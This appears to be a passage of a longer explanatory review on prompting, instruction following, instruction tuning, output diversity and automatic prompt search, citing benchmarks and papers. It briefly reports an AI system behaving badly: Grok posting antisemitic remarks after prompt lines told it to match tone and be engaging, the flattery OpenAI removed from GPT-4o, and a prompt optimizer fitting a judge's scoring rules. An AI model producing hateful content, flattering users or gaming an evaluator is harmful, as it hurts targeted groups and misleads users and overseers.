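That significance test compared only the top two configurations, so it doesn't show that examples are useless. On elementary maths, the bare instruction scored 54.5% and the similar examples scored 66.0%. But on yes-or-no reading questions, the bare instruction did best, with 90.0%. GPT-4o mini is also an old, small model, so the averages may not carry over to current models.

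### Many instructions at once

Real system prompts contain many rules, and models drop some of them. In the IFScale test (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025), 20 models had to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. Kutomanov reports that even the best models included only 68% of the words when the list had 500. On long lists, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 words, models missed those late in the list noticeably more often than those near the start. With still more words, the errors were spread evenly across the list.

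A model can follow nearly every rule and still almost never produce a fully compliant response. If it follows each of n rules with probability p, and the rules are independent, then:

probability of following all n rules = pⁿ

If a model follows each rule independently with probability 0.95, it has a 60% chance of following all of 10 rules and under a 2% chance of following all of 80. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested prompts with 10 to 160 rules, varying the rules' format and whether they appeared in the system prompt or the user's message. By 80 rules, almost every response from each of the five models broke at least one rule, regardless of format or placement. Placement mattered at least as much as format, but the same placement helped some models and hurt others.

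Evaluating responses with an LLM judge can hide this problem. When Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once, 65.7% of responses followed all of them according to an LLM judge, but 21.3% did according to a program.

Kutomanov tried to separate the effect of having many rules from the effect of having difficult ones by making every rule equally simple. Each rule told GPT-4o mini to replace one word with another in meaningless text, so the rules couldn't conflict and a program could check every replacement. Over 642,430 replacements, the model could follow about 37 rules with 95% accuracy, but only about 18 when every word needed replacing. Adding rules therefore reduces accuracy even when each rule is trivial, although these figures describe a single model from 2024.

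The rules in ordinary prompts may also be hard to satisfy together, such as "be thorough" and "use at most 50 words." In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that this tension grows as instructions accumulate and is an important reason why models follow fewer of them. Adding a corrective step after the model wrote its response raised the instruction-following rate by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

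Models often fail to follow unfamiliar instructions, even when given only one or two. IFEval uses only 25 types of constraint, and by 2025 even some models with 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced IFBench, which adds one or two constraints to each of 300 real user requests. The constraints come from 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints.

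They then used reinforcement learning on a separate set of constraints, with a program checking the answers. This raised a tuned 8-billion-parameter model's score on IFBench from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score for general chat quality on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The trained models tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, one may follow the rule but produce a poor recipe.

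### Losing instructions over a long conversation

An instruction given once at the start of a conversation has to work on every later turn. In a test called MMMT-IF, which Kutomanov also describes, models answered questions about images over 20 turns while users added up to six lasting requirements, such as one on sentence length. On average, three models followed 81% of the requirements on the first turn and 64% on the twentieth. When the researchers repeated all the requirements at the end of the input, the average rose by 22.3 points. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the requirements among the earlier messages, and users can reduce it by repeating them.

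*SEQUOR* (2026) extends the test to 50 turns, using constraints taken from real conversations and an LLM judge to check whether models follow them. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns with a single constraint, and by more than 40% when users added several constraints one after another. Replacing a constraint halfway through brought accuracy back to its starting level, but it then fell faster than before. In the setting with the full range of changes, the active constraints always appeared within the previous 15 turns, so models weren't failing simply because the text had dropped out of their input.

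The decline is steeper when each turn adds a constraint and the answer must satisfy all of them. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 72% on the first turn to 6% on the tenth, and that of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, fell from 93% to 40%. The paper concludes that greater capability raises accuracy on every turn but does not slow the decline. But the larger model kept 43% of its initial accuracy, and the smaller one only 8%. Some of the fall again follows from pⁿ, since there are more constraints to break on turn ten than on turn one.

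### When the system prompt and the user disagree

A company might use the system prompt to tell its assistant to discuss only the company's products, and a user might then ask for help with a tax return. Only the role markers distinguish the two instructions, and nothing in the network's structure gives the system prompt priority, so developers have to train the model to rank instructions by source.

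OpenAI researchers described one method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They made two kinds of training example. For instructions that agree, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts at different levels, and trained the model to give the response it would have given to the whole. For instructions that conflict, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. If s is the system prompt and u a conflicting instruction from a user, the aim is:

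p(y | s, u; θ′) ≈ p(y | s; θ)

The ranking this produces is a learned tendency, so it can fail. IHEval, a 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues with 3,538 examples, found that every model tested did much worse when instructions of different rank conflicted than when they agreed. The best open model resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly.

OpenAI sets out the ranking it wants in its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. It published a new version on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within what the developers allow. Under this scheme, the user with the tax return would not get help with it, but could still ask for shorter answers about the products.

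The document's rules also differ in rank. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the new version with the old one and found the order essentially unchanged. Root-level rules come only from the Model Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, while guidelines are weak defaults that can give way to what the context implies. However, the rule about controlling and communicating an action's side effects moved from root level to user level, which thezvi regrets.

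The new version puts more weight on what people mean than on their literal words. It organises the guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. For example, a model helping someone compare job offers may use a preference for regular hours that they mentioned earlier, provided it states this assumption and lets them correct it. OpenAI also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, on the grounds that style should depend on the user. A user or developer can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one on a guess that the person wants to hear it. That would be a milder form of the flattery OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o.

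These are goals rather than measurements. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the document.

### "You are an expert"

Many prompting guides recommend telling the model that it is an expert in the subject. This could plausibly change how an answer sounds, but it adds no facts. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested the advice in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. They wrote 12 roles, including a mathematician, a programmer and a safety monitor, each in short, medium and long versions, and tried them on six models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

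On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the main comparison gave 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest role and 66.3% with the longest. On the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, marked out of 10, roles helped in five categories and hurt in three:

| Category | Change in score with an expert role |
|---|---|
| Extracting information from a text | +0.65 |
| Science and engineering | +0.60 |
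| Reasoning | +0.40 |
| Maths | −0.10 |
| Humanities | −0.20 |
| Coding | −0.65 |

Writing and role-play also improved. The clearest gain was in safety, where a long description of a safety monitor raised the share of attacks the model refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%.

In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked to draft an email requesting feedback on a report. When given the role of a writer, it added a subject line and a list of specific points, and its score rose from 7 to 9. In another example, a model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. With no role, it correctly answered 35/36, but in the role of a mathematician, it miscounted the outcomes and scored 1.5.

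Hu and colleagues attribute this to where the model learned each ability. In their account, tone, format and refusal come from instruction tuning, and giving the model a role strengthens them. They suggest that a role also interferes with the recall of facts, which come mainly from pretraining, by putting the model into a mode of following instructions. The results support the claim about recall less well, because MT-Bench has only ten questions per category and the small drop in maths could easily be chance.

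Results for individual models also don't all fit the summary. Mistral 7B did worse with a matching expert role in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing. For Llama 3.1 8B, matching roles cut the MMLU score on social science from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so worse recall of facts alone can't explain the drop. More likely, the role led the model to answer in a form that the test didn't count, or biased its choice of option.

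These results suggest giving the model a role to control tone, layout and refusals, and leaving the role out when only accuracy matters. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zheng and colleagues (2024), which tried 162 roles and found no reliable benefit. Larger models may react differently.

### The Grok prompt of July 2025

Style instructions can also change the substance of what a model writes, as xAI found with its chatbot Grok, which replies publicly when users of the social network X tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler.

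xAI published an explanation on 12 July. It blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the bot, which had been live for 16 hours, and said that the underlying language model was not the cause. The update had brought back old instructions. To find out which of them were responsible, xAI tested the prompt with different lines removed, and it identified three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

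xAI said these lines led Grok to prioritize being engaging over its other values. When a thread already contained hateful posts, the instruction to match its tone led Grok to add more hateful posts. The company removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than its model, and it didn't publish the results of its tests. Still, the explanation is plausible. The second and third lines would be harmless in most conversations, and a developer who tried them on friendly posts would have seen nothing wrong. A system prompt applies to every conversation, including the ones its author didn't think of. In this respect it resembles a change to the weights, although it is much quicker to undo.

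### Which failures have shrunk

Models have improved most clearly at following many instructions at once. In IFScale, GPT-4o's accuracy fell rapidly as soon as the number of instructions began to grow, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed almost every instruction up to a certain number, then began to fail. o3 also did better than the other leading models of mid-2025 on IFBench.

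Results in long conversations are more mixed. Over SEQUOR's 50 turns, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters stayed above 70%, though their scores dropped by 9% and 13%. Most of the other models ended below 60%. The problem has become smaller, but even the best models still got worse as the conversation went on.

Long, realistic system prompts remain hard for models to follow. On AgentIF, a 2025 test built from the instructions of real AI agents, even the best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of those instructions. Conditional rules and descriptions of software tools were among the hardest parts. On AdvancedIF, a set of 1,645 expert-written conversations, some of which test system prompts, GPT-5 met every requirement in 77.9% of cases, as judged by an LLM. The two tests differ too much for the gap between these scores to measure progress, and neither includes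 models from late 2026.

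## Does instruction tuning make a model easier or harder to steer by prompt?

Instruction tuning makes a model easier to steer towards one good answer. A user can ask for a summary or a sonnet in plain words, without examples. Measurements of program length by Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that a tuned model also needs far less added information. But a tuned model is often harder to steer when the user wants a range of different answers, answers in stated proportions, or text that doesn't sound like an assistant.

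### A hundred coin flips

Suppose a user asks a model to flip a fair coin in each of 100 separate conversations. A good imitation of the coin would give about 50 heads, and almost always between 40 and 60. The model only has to give "heads" and "tails" equal probability, because the sampling software supplies the randomness.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, ran this test 200 times on each model. Per 100 flips, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B split about 55 to 45 and the tuned version 91 to 9. The base version of Mistral 7B split 61 to 39 and the tuned version 84 to 16. The tuned Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer every time.

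They measure error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the target, so a split of 91 to 9 has an error of 0.41 when the target is 50 to 50. Over five tasks of this kind, tuning raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. There were exceptions, such as a target of 70% to 30%, which the tuned Llama matched almost exactly and its base model did not.

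Asking for all the flips in one response is a different task, because each flip can depend on the ones already written. West and Potts asked Llama 3.1 models for random whole numbers from 0 to 10. When they asked for one number at a time, the tuned models gave 7 far too often, while the base models favored it only slightly. When they asked for ten at once, the tuned models spread their choices more evenly, but their lists most often had no repeats, which happens in only about 1 in 650 truly random lists. A tuned model that writes 100 coin flips in a row may therefore get close to 50 heads but produce too few long runs.

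Being predictable can be a disadvantage. West and Potts also had models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their probabilities for the next move. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 34% of rounds and lost 49%, while Meta's tuned version won 17% and lost 67%.

Some researchers use models in place of survey respondents, with a prompt that describes a person's age, sex, race, education, income and party. People who share these traits still disagree, so the model's answers should vary when a question is repeated. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 20 questions as five different people, 50 times each, and in 57% of cases it gave the same answer all 50 times. On a larger set of 100 questions, the error against real American survey results was 0.46. When they instead asked GPT-4o to estimate the percentages, the error fell to 0.22.

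### Steering with examples

Examples in a prompt can bring out something a model can already do, such as translation. They can also supply information it couldn't otherwise have, such as how a particular person answers survey questions. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call a model's ability to use this second kind of example "in-context steerability".

The researchers measured how well prompts steer a model on more than 90 tasks. Each prompt contains a description and some examples from a single source, such as up to 21 answers that one person gave to the World Values Survey, and the model has to predict the next answer. The researchers recorded how often the model's first choice was right and how much probability it gave to the actual answer. They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried three prompt formats on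 the tuned models to avoid putting them at a disadvantage.

Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, which also included examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So tuned models can still learn from examples, but they do worse when the examples call for something other than their usual answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give a model expectations too strong for a few examples to override. In the Bayesian account of prompting, this would mean that one kind of text starts with nearly all the probability.

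Instruction tuning often lowers accuracy only slightly but changes the model's confidence much more. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's first choice was right 42.1% of the time before tuning and 40.4% after, but the probability it typically gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Llama's fell only from about 21% to 17%. Tuning can therefore be a large loss for a user who wants to know how likely each answer is, even when the model's single best guess is almost as accurate as before.

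Sorensen and colleagues also tested variety, using 22 tasks with many correct answers that a program could check. They generated 100 responses to each prompt and counted how many different correct ones there were. The averages for the three model families were:

| Prompt | Base | Tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
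| Description and three examples | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

When the prompt contained only a description, fewer than 20% of the base models' responses were valid, so ordinary tuning doubled the number of different correct answers. But the base models produced twice as many as the tuned ones when the prompt also included examples.

The last column shows the researchers' own training method, which starts from the base model. Each training document describes a task and then lists many outputs from the same source in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs. Many different outputs could come first, so the model minimizes its loss on the first one by spreading its probability over everything that fits the description. For later outputs, it can lower its loss by also using the earlier ones.

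Spectrum Tuning worked on tasks from sources not used in training. In 21 comparisons with real distributions, such as survey results and book ratings, its models matched the distribution better than the base models in 10 cases and about equally well in another 10. Ordinary tuning made the match worse in 20 of the 21. But Spectrum Tuning doesn't produce a good general assistant. On standard ability tests, its models did about as well as their base models and generally worse than the ordinary tuned versions, and they often ignored precise limits such as "in five words".

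### Leaving the default style

Tuned models are also worse at continuing a text in someone else's style. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres and compared each continuation with the real one. They scored style on six scales built from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. One scale runs from involved, conversational writing to dense information. Base models continued the text without instructions, but tuned models tended to summarise it or answer questions in it, so the researchers also told them to continue in the same manner and style.

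In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the style of the human texts. Its average shift in style was about as large as the difference between the two halves of the human texts. Most models wrote text that was denser with information and had more explicit references. Changing the temperature from 0 to 1 had no systematic effect.

The prompt had a large effect. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in late 2023, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own under the short instruction. So some of what readers recognise as a tuned model's voice may come from the system prompt.

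The test suits base models, but only if they were trained on enough text in the language. In Czech, neither Llama nor OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 produced usable text, and a tuned model, Claude 3 Opus, gave the best result.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that variety falls partly because people prefer text that feels familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and find easy to process. If raters do this too, the reward for a response y contains a bonus for being typical:

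reward(y) = quality(y) + α log p₀(y)

Here p₀ is the base model's probability, which serves as a measure of how typical the response is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the reweighting formula for preference training gives:

new probability = p₀(y)^γ × exp(quality(y)/β) / Z, where γ = 1 + α/β

When responses are equally good, only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model gives probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three survey answers that raters consider equally good. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3, and the probabilities become 78%, 17% and 5%, which favors the most common answer even more.

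To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses, matching responses to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

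This is good evidence that ratings favour typical text, but weaker evidence that the preference is a bias, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable. The test also doesn't show how much variety would remain if developers removed the effect from their data.

Preference training can't be the only cause, because variety also falls without it. According to its developer, the tuned Mistral model in the coin test had only supervised fine-tuning. For OLMo 2, Jang and colleagues found that the average error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training in itself doesn't seem to be responsible, because a version of Qwen2.5 with additional pretraining, mostly on code, did no worse than the original base model.

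The choice of training examples also matters. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras generated 16 responses per prompt from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The reasoning version lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning, where all its examples came from two other models. The instruct version, which learned from more sources, was 38% below the base model at that stage and lost another 23 percentage points in DPO. Hamilton and Mimno, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), traced one open model's tendency to write stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in its tuning data.

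### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a prompting method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In their example, five separate requests for one joke all produced the same joke about coffee getting mugged, while the new prompt produced five different jokes. The reasoning is that the model favors the most typical response, and the most typical list of jokes contains several different ones.

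In *Verbalized Sampling*, people rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. In creative writing, the method produced gains of 1.6 to 2.1 times over single requests on an automatic measure of variety, and it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent advantage from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities with an ordinary request for all of them and 87.2% with a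 request for answers and their probabilities. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities, covering 93.8% against 92.4%.

These results suggest that tuning leaves much of a model's knowledge of the alternatives intact. Jang and colleagues found the same with stated proportions. When they asked for one draw at a time, the average error was 0.52, and telling the model to reason step by step reduced it only to 0.43. When they asked for the whole distribution at once, the error was 0.03. For coin flips or simulated survey answers, it is therefore best to ask the model for the percentages and sample from them with ordinary software.

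Raising the temperature is not a practical alternative. On some tasks, the tuned model's first choice scored 14 points higher than its second before the softmax, so restoring a 70:30 split would take a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI allows at most 2. For simulations that need a separate answer from each imaginary person, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the question's wording and the order of the options, which reduced GPT-4o's survey error from 0.46 to 0.36.

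### Was the lost variety worth having?

Output can be varied but useless, as random characters are, so some of the variety a base model loses in tuning doesn't matter. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore counted only usable variety. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and generated 32 programs for each. A program counted if it ran without errors, and two programs counted as different if they gave different outputs on the same tests. Preference-tuned models produced more different working programs than base models did. Their working programs included more duplicates than those of models with only supervised fine-tuning, but they wrote so many more working programs that they still produced more different ones.

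This seems to contradict Sorensen and colleagues, who also counted only correct answers and found base models ahead when the prompt contained examples. The prompts may explain the difference, since Sorensen and colleagues used examples of the task itself, while Shypula and colleagues used either no examples or the same two simple ones for every task. A base model's variety is useful only if the prompt gets it to produce valid answers often enough.

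How much of the lost variety is a real loss also varies by task. Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the fall in variety on IFEval remained when they counted only correct responses, compared with 38% on a set of programming problems. In fiction, an LLM judge preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 tuned-model stories contained the equivalent of 2.6 different ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The tuned model is therefore better for a reader who wants one story, but may not be for a writer looking for 16 ideas.

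Most people who use an assistant need one good answer, such as how to get wine out of a wool jumper. Variety matters when somebody will use many responses together, as in a simulated survey, or when developers use a model to write training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 maths problems and trained a small Qwen3 base model on them, with solutions from a larger model. Before this training, the small model averaged 40.7% on three maths tests. Training on problems requested one at a time lowered the average to 34.5%, while training on problems from verbalized sampling raised it to 45.5%.

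Repeated attempts at a hard problem need variety too, since a second attempt is useless if it repeats the first. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) gives mathematical proofs and automated research as examples. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which base models outperformed versions trained with reinforcement learning when both could make many attempts.

On contested questions, a single response can sometimes cover several viewpoints, as Lake and colleagues observed of tuned models. Asking for several viewpoints helps, but training can help more. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) scored how well a tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model covered a list of human-reviewed perspectives on everyday moral situations. The model scored 16.6 with a prompt that didn't explicitly ask for several perspectives,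 27.2 with one that did, and 46.7 after reinforcement learning that rewarded coverage. The training and test questions came from the same collection, which probably favoured the trained model.

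## When is more training better than a better prompt?

Suppose a laundry company runs its assistant on a tuned model, and the assistant keeps telling customers to wash wool in hot water. The company could add a line to the system prompt, have a program search for a better prompt, or train the model further. It makes sense to start with the prompt because it is easy to change and undo. Training becomes the better choice when prompts stop helping, when the behaviour has to persist even when users try to change it, or when the company sends a long prompt millions of times.

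Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare ways of adapting a model by criteria such as data, computing cost, side effects and reversibility. Similar criteria apply to the company's options:

| | Writing a prompt | Automatic prompt search | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | None, or a few examples | Tasks with a way to score the answers | Often hundreds or thousands of good responses, or scored tasks |
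| Cost | Staff time, plus extra text in every call | The search, plus extra text in every call | Collecting the data and running the training |
| Undoing it | Delete the text | Delete the text | Go back to the old weights |
| Side effects | Only in conversations with the prompt | Only in conversations with the prompt | Possible in any response |
| Durability | Users can often override it | Users can often override it | Harder to override, but tied to one model |

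### How automatic prompt search works

Prompt optimization is an automatic search for a prompt that scores well on a task. No known method finds the best prompt quickly in every case, but a search only has to find a good one. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that learns from written records of what went wrong:

1. Score the starting prompt on a set of validation examples and put it in a pool of candidates.
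2. Pick a prompt from the pool and run it on a few training examples, keeping the model's reasoning, its use of tools and any error messages.
3. Show a language model the prompt, these records and feedback on the answers, and have it rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new prompt on the same few examples. If the score improves, test the prompt on the validation examples and add it to the pool. Otherwise, discard it.
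5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the best average validation score.

The laundry company might find in its records that the model treats all knitwear as cotton. It could then rewrite the prompt to tell the model to ask about the fibre before recommending a temperature.

In step 2, GEPA finds the top-scoring prompts for each validation example and drops any that another prompt beats overall. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring prompts that lead on more examples, so it picks a prompt that leads on six examples twice as often as one that leads on three. A prompt that is mediocre on average can still be chosen if it has solved something the others can't. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always rewriting the best prompt.

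The resulting prompts can be long and specific. One began as a single line telling the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary of the first document found, and grew to about a page. The final version told the model to look for what the first document lacked instead of paraphrasing the question. For example, if that document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

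### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. Both started from Qwen3 8B, which was already tuned. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts) per task, and GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051.

| Task | Before | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
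| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against several documents (HoVer) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Keeping private details out of requests (PUPA) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Other maths (LiveBench-Math) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

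GEPA's average lead of six points comes almost entirely from the first two tasks, which both involve searching for documents. On these tasks, a model may mainly need to be told what to look for. On the other four, GEPA averages 53.6 and reinforcement learning averages 53.0. Reinforcement learning did better on competition maths, where a written tip is less likely to help.

GEPA also received more information than GRPO, which got only a score for each attempt, while GEPA got feedback on why an attempt had failed. 24,000 rollouts is not a large training run, since some projects use hundreds of thousands. The result is good evidence that prompt search learns more from a small number of rollouts, but it doesn't show that prompt search would still do better with a large number.

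### When the search fails

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, found that GEPA raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on IFBench from 35.0% to 39.1% but did nothing for its score on AIME 2025, which went from 47.0% to 46.9%. Their explanation is that a search can only improve a prompt if it can tell good prompts from bad ones. Suppose it tries N prompts on one question, with M attempts each, and prompt n succeeds with probability pₙ. The expected variance of the measured scores is then:

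(N − 1)/N² × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average success rate. The first term is noise, because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The second is the real difference between prompts. On IFBench, the real differences were larger than the noise, and on AIME they were smaller. With one attempt at each of 30 questions that a model has an even chance of solving, the random error in a prompt's score is about nine percentage points, enough to hide a prompt that is four points better.

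Adding more questions reduces the noise in prompts' average scores but can also shrink the real differences between them. If one prompt solves a geometry question 70% of the time and an algebra question 30% of the time, and another prompt does the reverse, their scores differ by 40 points on each question but have the same average. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a prompt-writing model on only two AIME questions, chosen because prompts differed most on them. The resulting prompt raised the AIME 2025 score from 47.0% to 54.0%. Training on a different pair raised it to only 50.1%, and training on single questions gave little or no gain. On IFBench, where a prompt that helps with one request tends to help with others, using all 64 training questions worked better.

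A prompt search can also fit the training examples too closely. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an AI agent added maths tips to a prompt, which raised training accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.2%. In *SAGE* (2026), one search added rules until the prompt reached about 12,000 tokens, and that prompt did poorly on the test set.

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) distinguish errors of format or procedure, which a better prompt can fix, from failures caused by missing knowledge or a short output limit, which it can't. When they cut a model off after 150 tokens, no prompt search method helped. On 190 difficult science questions, the prompt optimizer GEPA tried 28 rewrites and accepted none. They also found no significant gains on a strong reasoning model, qwen3.8-flash, but many of their tests used only 20 examples and could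 have missed small gains.

GEPA did improve GPT-6's score on a financial task in the same study, from 0.70 to 0.89. Yang and Li report the gain as 0.14, which doesn't match those scores. They attribute about a quarter of it to GEPA fitting the prompt to the judge's scoring rules. A developer should therefore check the winning prompt with a different measure from the one used in the search.

How prompts are rewritten may matter less than trying them and scoring the results. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, replaced GEPA's analysis of failures with a simpler procedure: a model proposes prompts after seeing random examples, and the program keeps the best. With GPT-4.1 mini, this matched GEPA's average over six tasks with 55% fewer rollouts and cost $7.70 per task instead of $11.34. GEPA was still six points ahead on HotpotQA, and the comparison rests on a single run, but a company could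 reasonably try the simpler method first.

Better prompt writers can still find gains that GEPA misses. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten of another model's attempts and write a prompt for it. On a set of puzzles, its prompts raised accuracy by 16.8 points to 52%, compared with 45% for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol. The trained model beat GEPA on two of three benchmarks, while Claude Opus 5 wrote the best prompts for the third, a planning test. There was plenty of room to improve, because the model receiving the prompts ran at low reasoning effort on benchmarks chosen because more reasoning helps. Even so, Singhal and colleagues had to discard up to half of the questions in some training sets because the prompt made no difference to whether the model got them right.

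### Training the prompt and the weights together

Developers can combine training and prompting by alternating between them, as Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. GEPA, a prompt optimizer, first finds several good prompts for the current model. Reinforcement learning then updates the weights for six steps, with the model's attempts spread across those prompts. Next, GEPA searches for prompts that suit the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

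They tested this on HoVer-hard, a difficult version of the claim-checking task, and on CodeIO, where the model predicts what a program will output. The figures are percentages of correct answers from Qwen3 8B:

| Method | HoVer-hard | CodeIO |
|---|---|---|
| No further changes | 2.6 | 22.8 |
| GEPA alone | 10.1 | 30.2 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 19.7 | 41.4 |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 19.3 | 41.5 |
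| Alternating | 22.9 | 43.7 |

Starting with a good prompt made no lasting difference, apparently because reinforcement learning eventually taught the model the same things. Giving the first search the same budget as the alternating method didn't help either.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the opposite order on HoVer-hard with a different scoring procedure, so their figures don't belong in the table. Reinforcement learning alone scored 16.4%, adding GEPA afterwards raised this to 19.3%, and alternating the two reached 21.2%. The 1.9-point gap between the last two is small for a test of 221 problems, but alternating came first in every comparison.

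The alternating method produces a model that depends on its prompt. Without the prompt, the trained weights scored 11.6% on HoVer-hard, below the 16.4% from reinforcement learning alone. With a prompt optimized for the original model, they scored 17.9%. A company that trains this way has to keep the weights and the prompt together. But in maths, nearly all the improvement came from the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%.

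Searching for prompts adds 18% to 48% more rollouts to each training step. But the alternating method needed fewer steps to match the best score from reinforcement learning alone, so it used about half as many rollouts in total on HoVer-hard and CodeIO and 16% fewer on maths.

### Facts in the prompt and facts trained in

The laundry company may also want its assistant to know certain facts, such as which branches clean leather. It can put the facts in the prompt or train the model on them, and the model draws different conclusions in the two cases.

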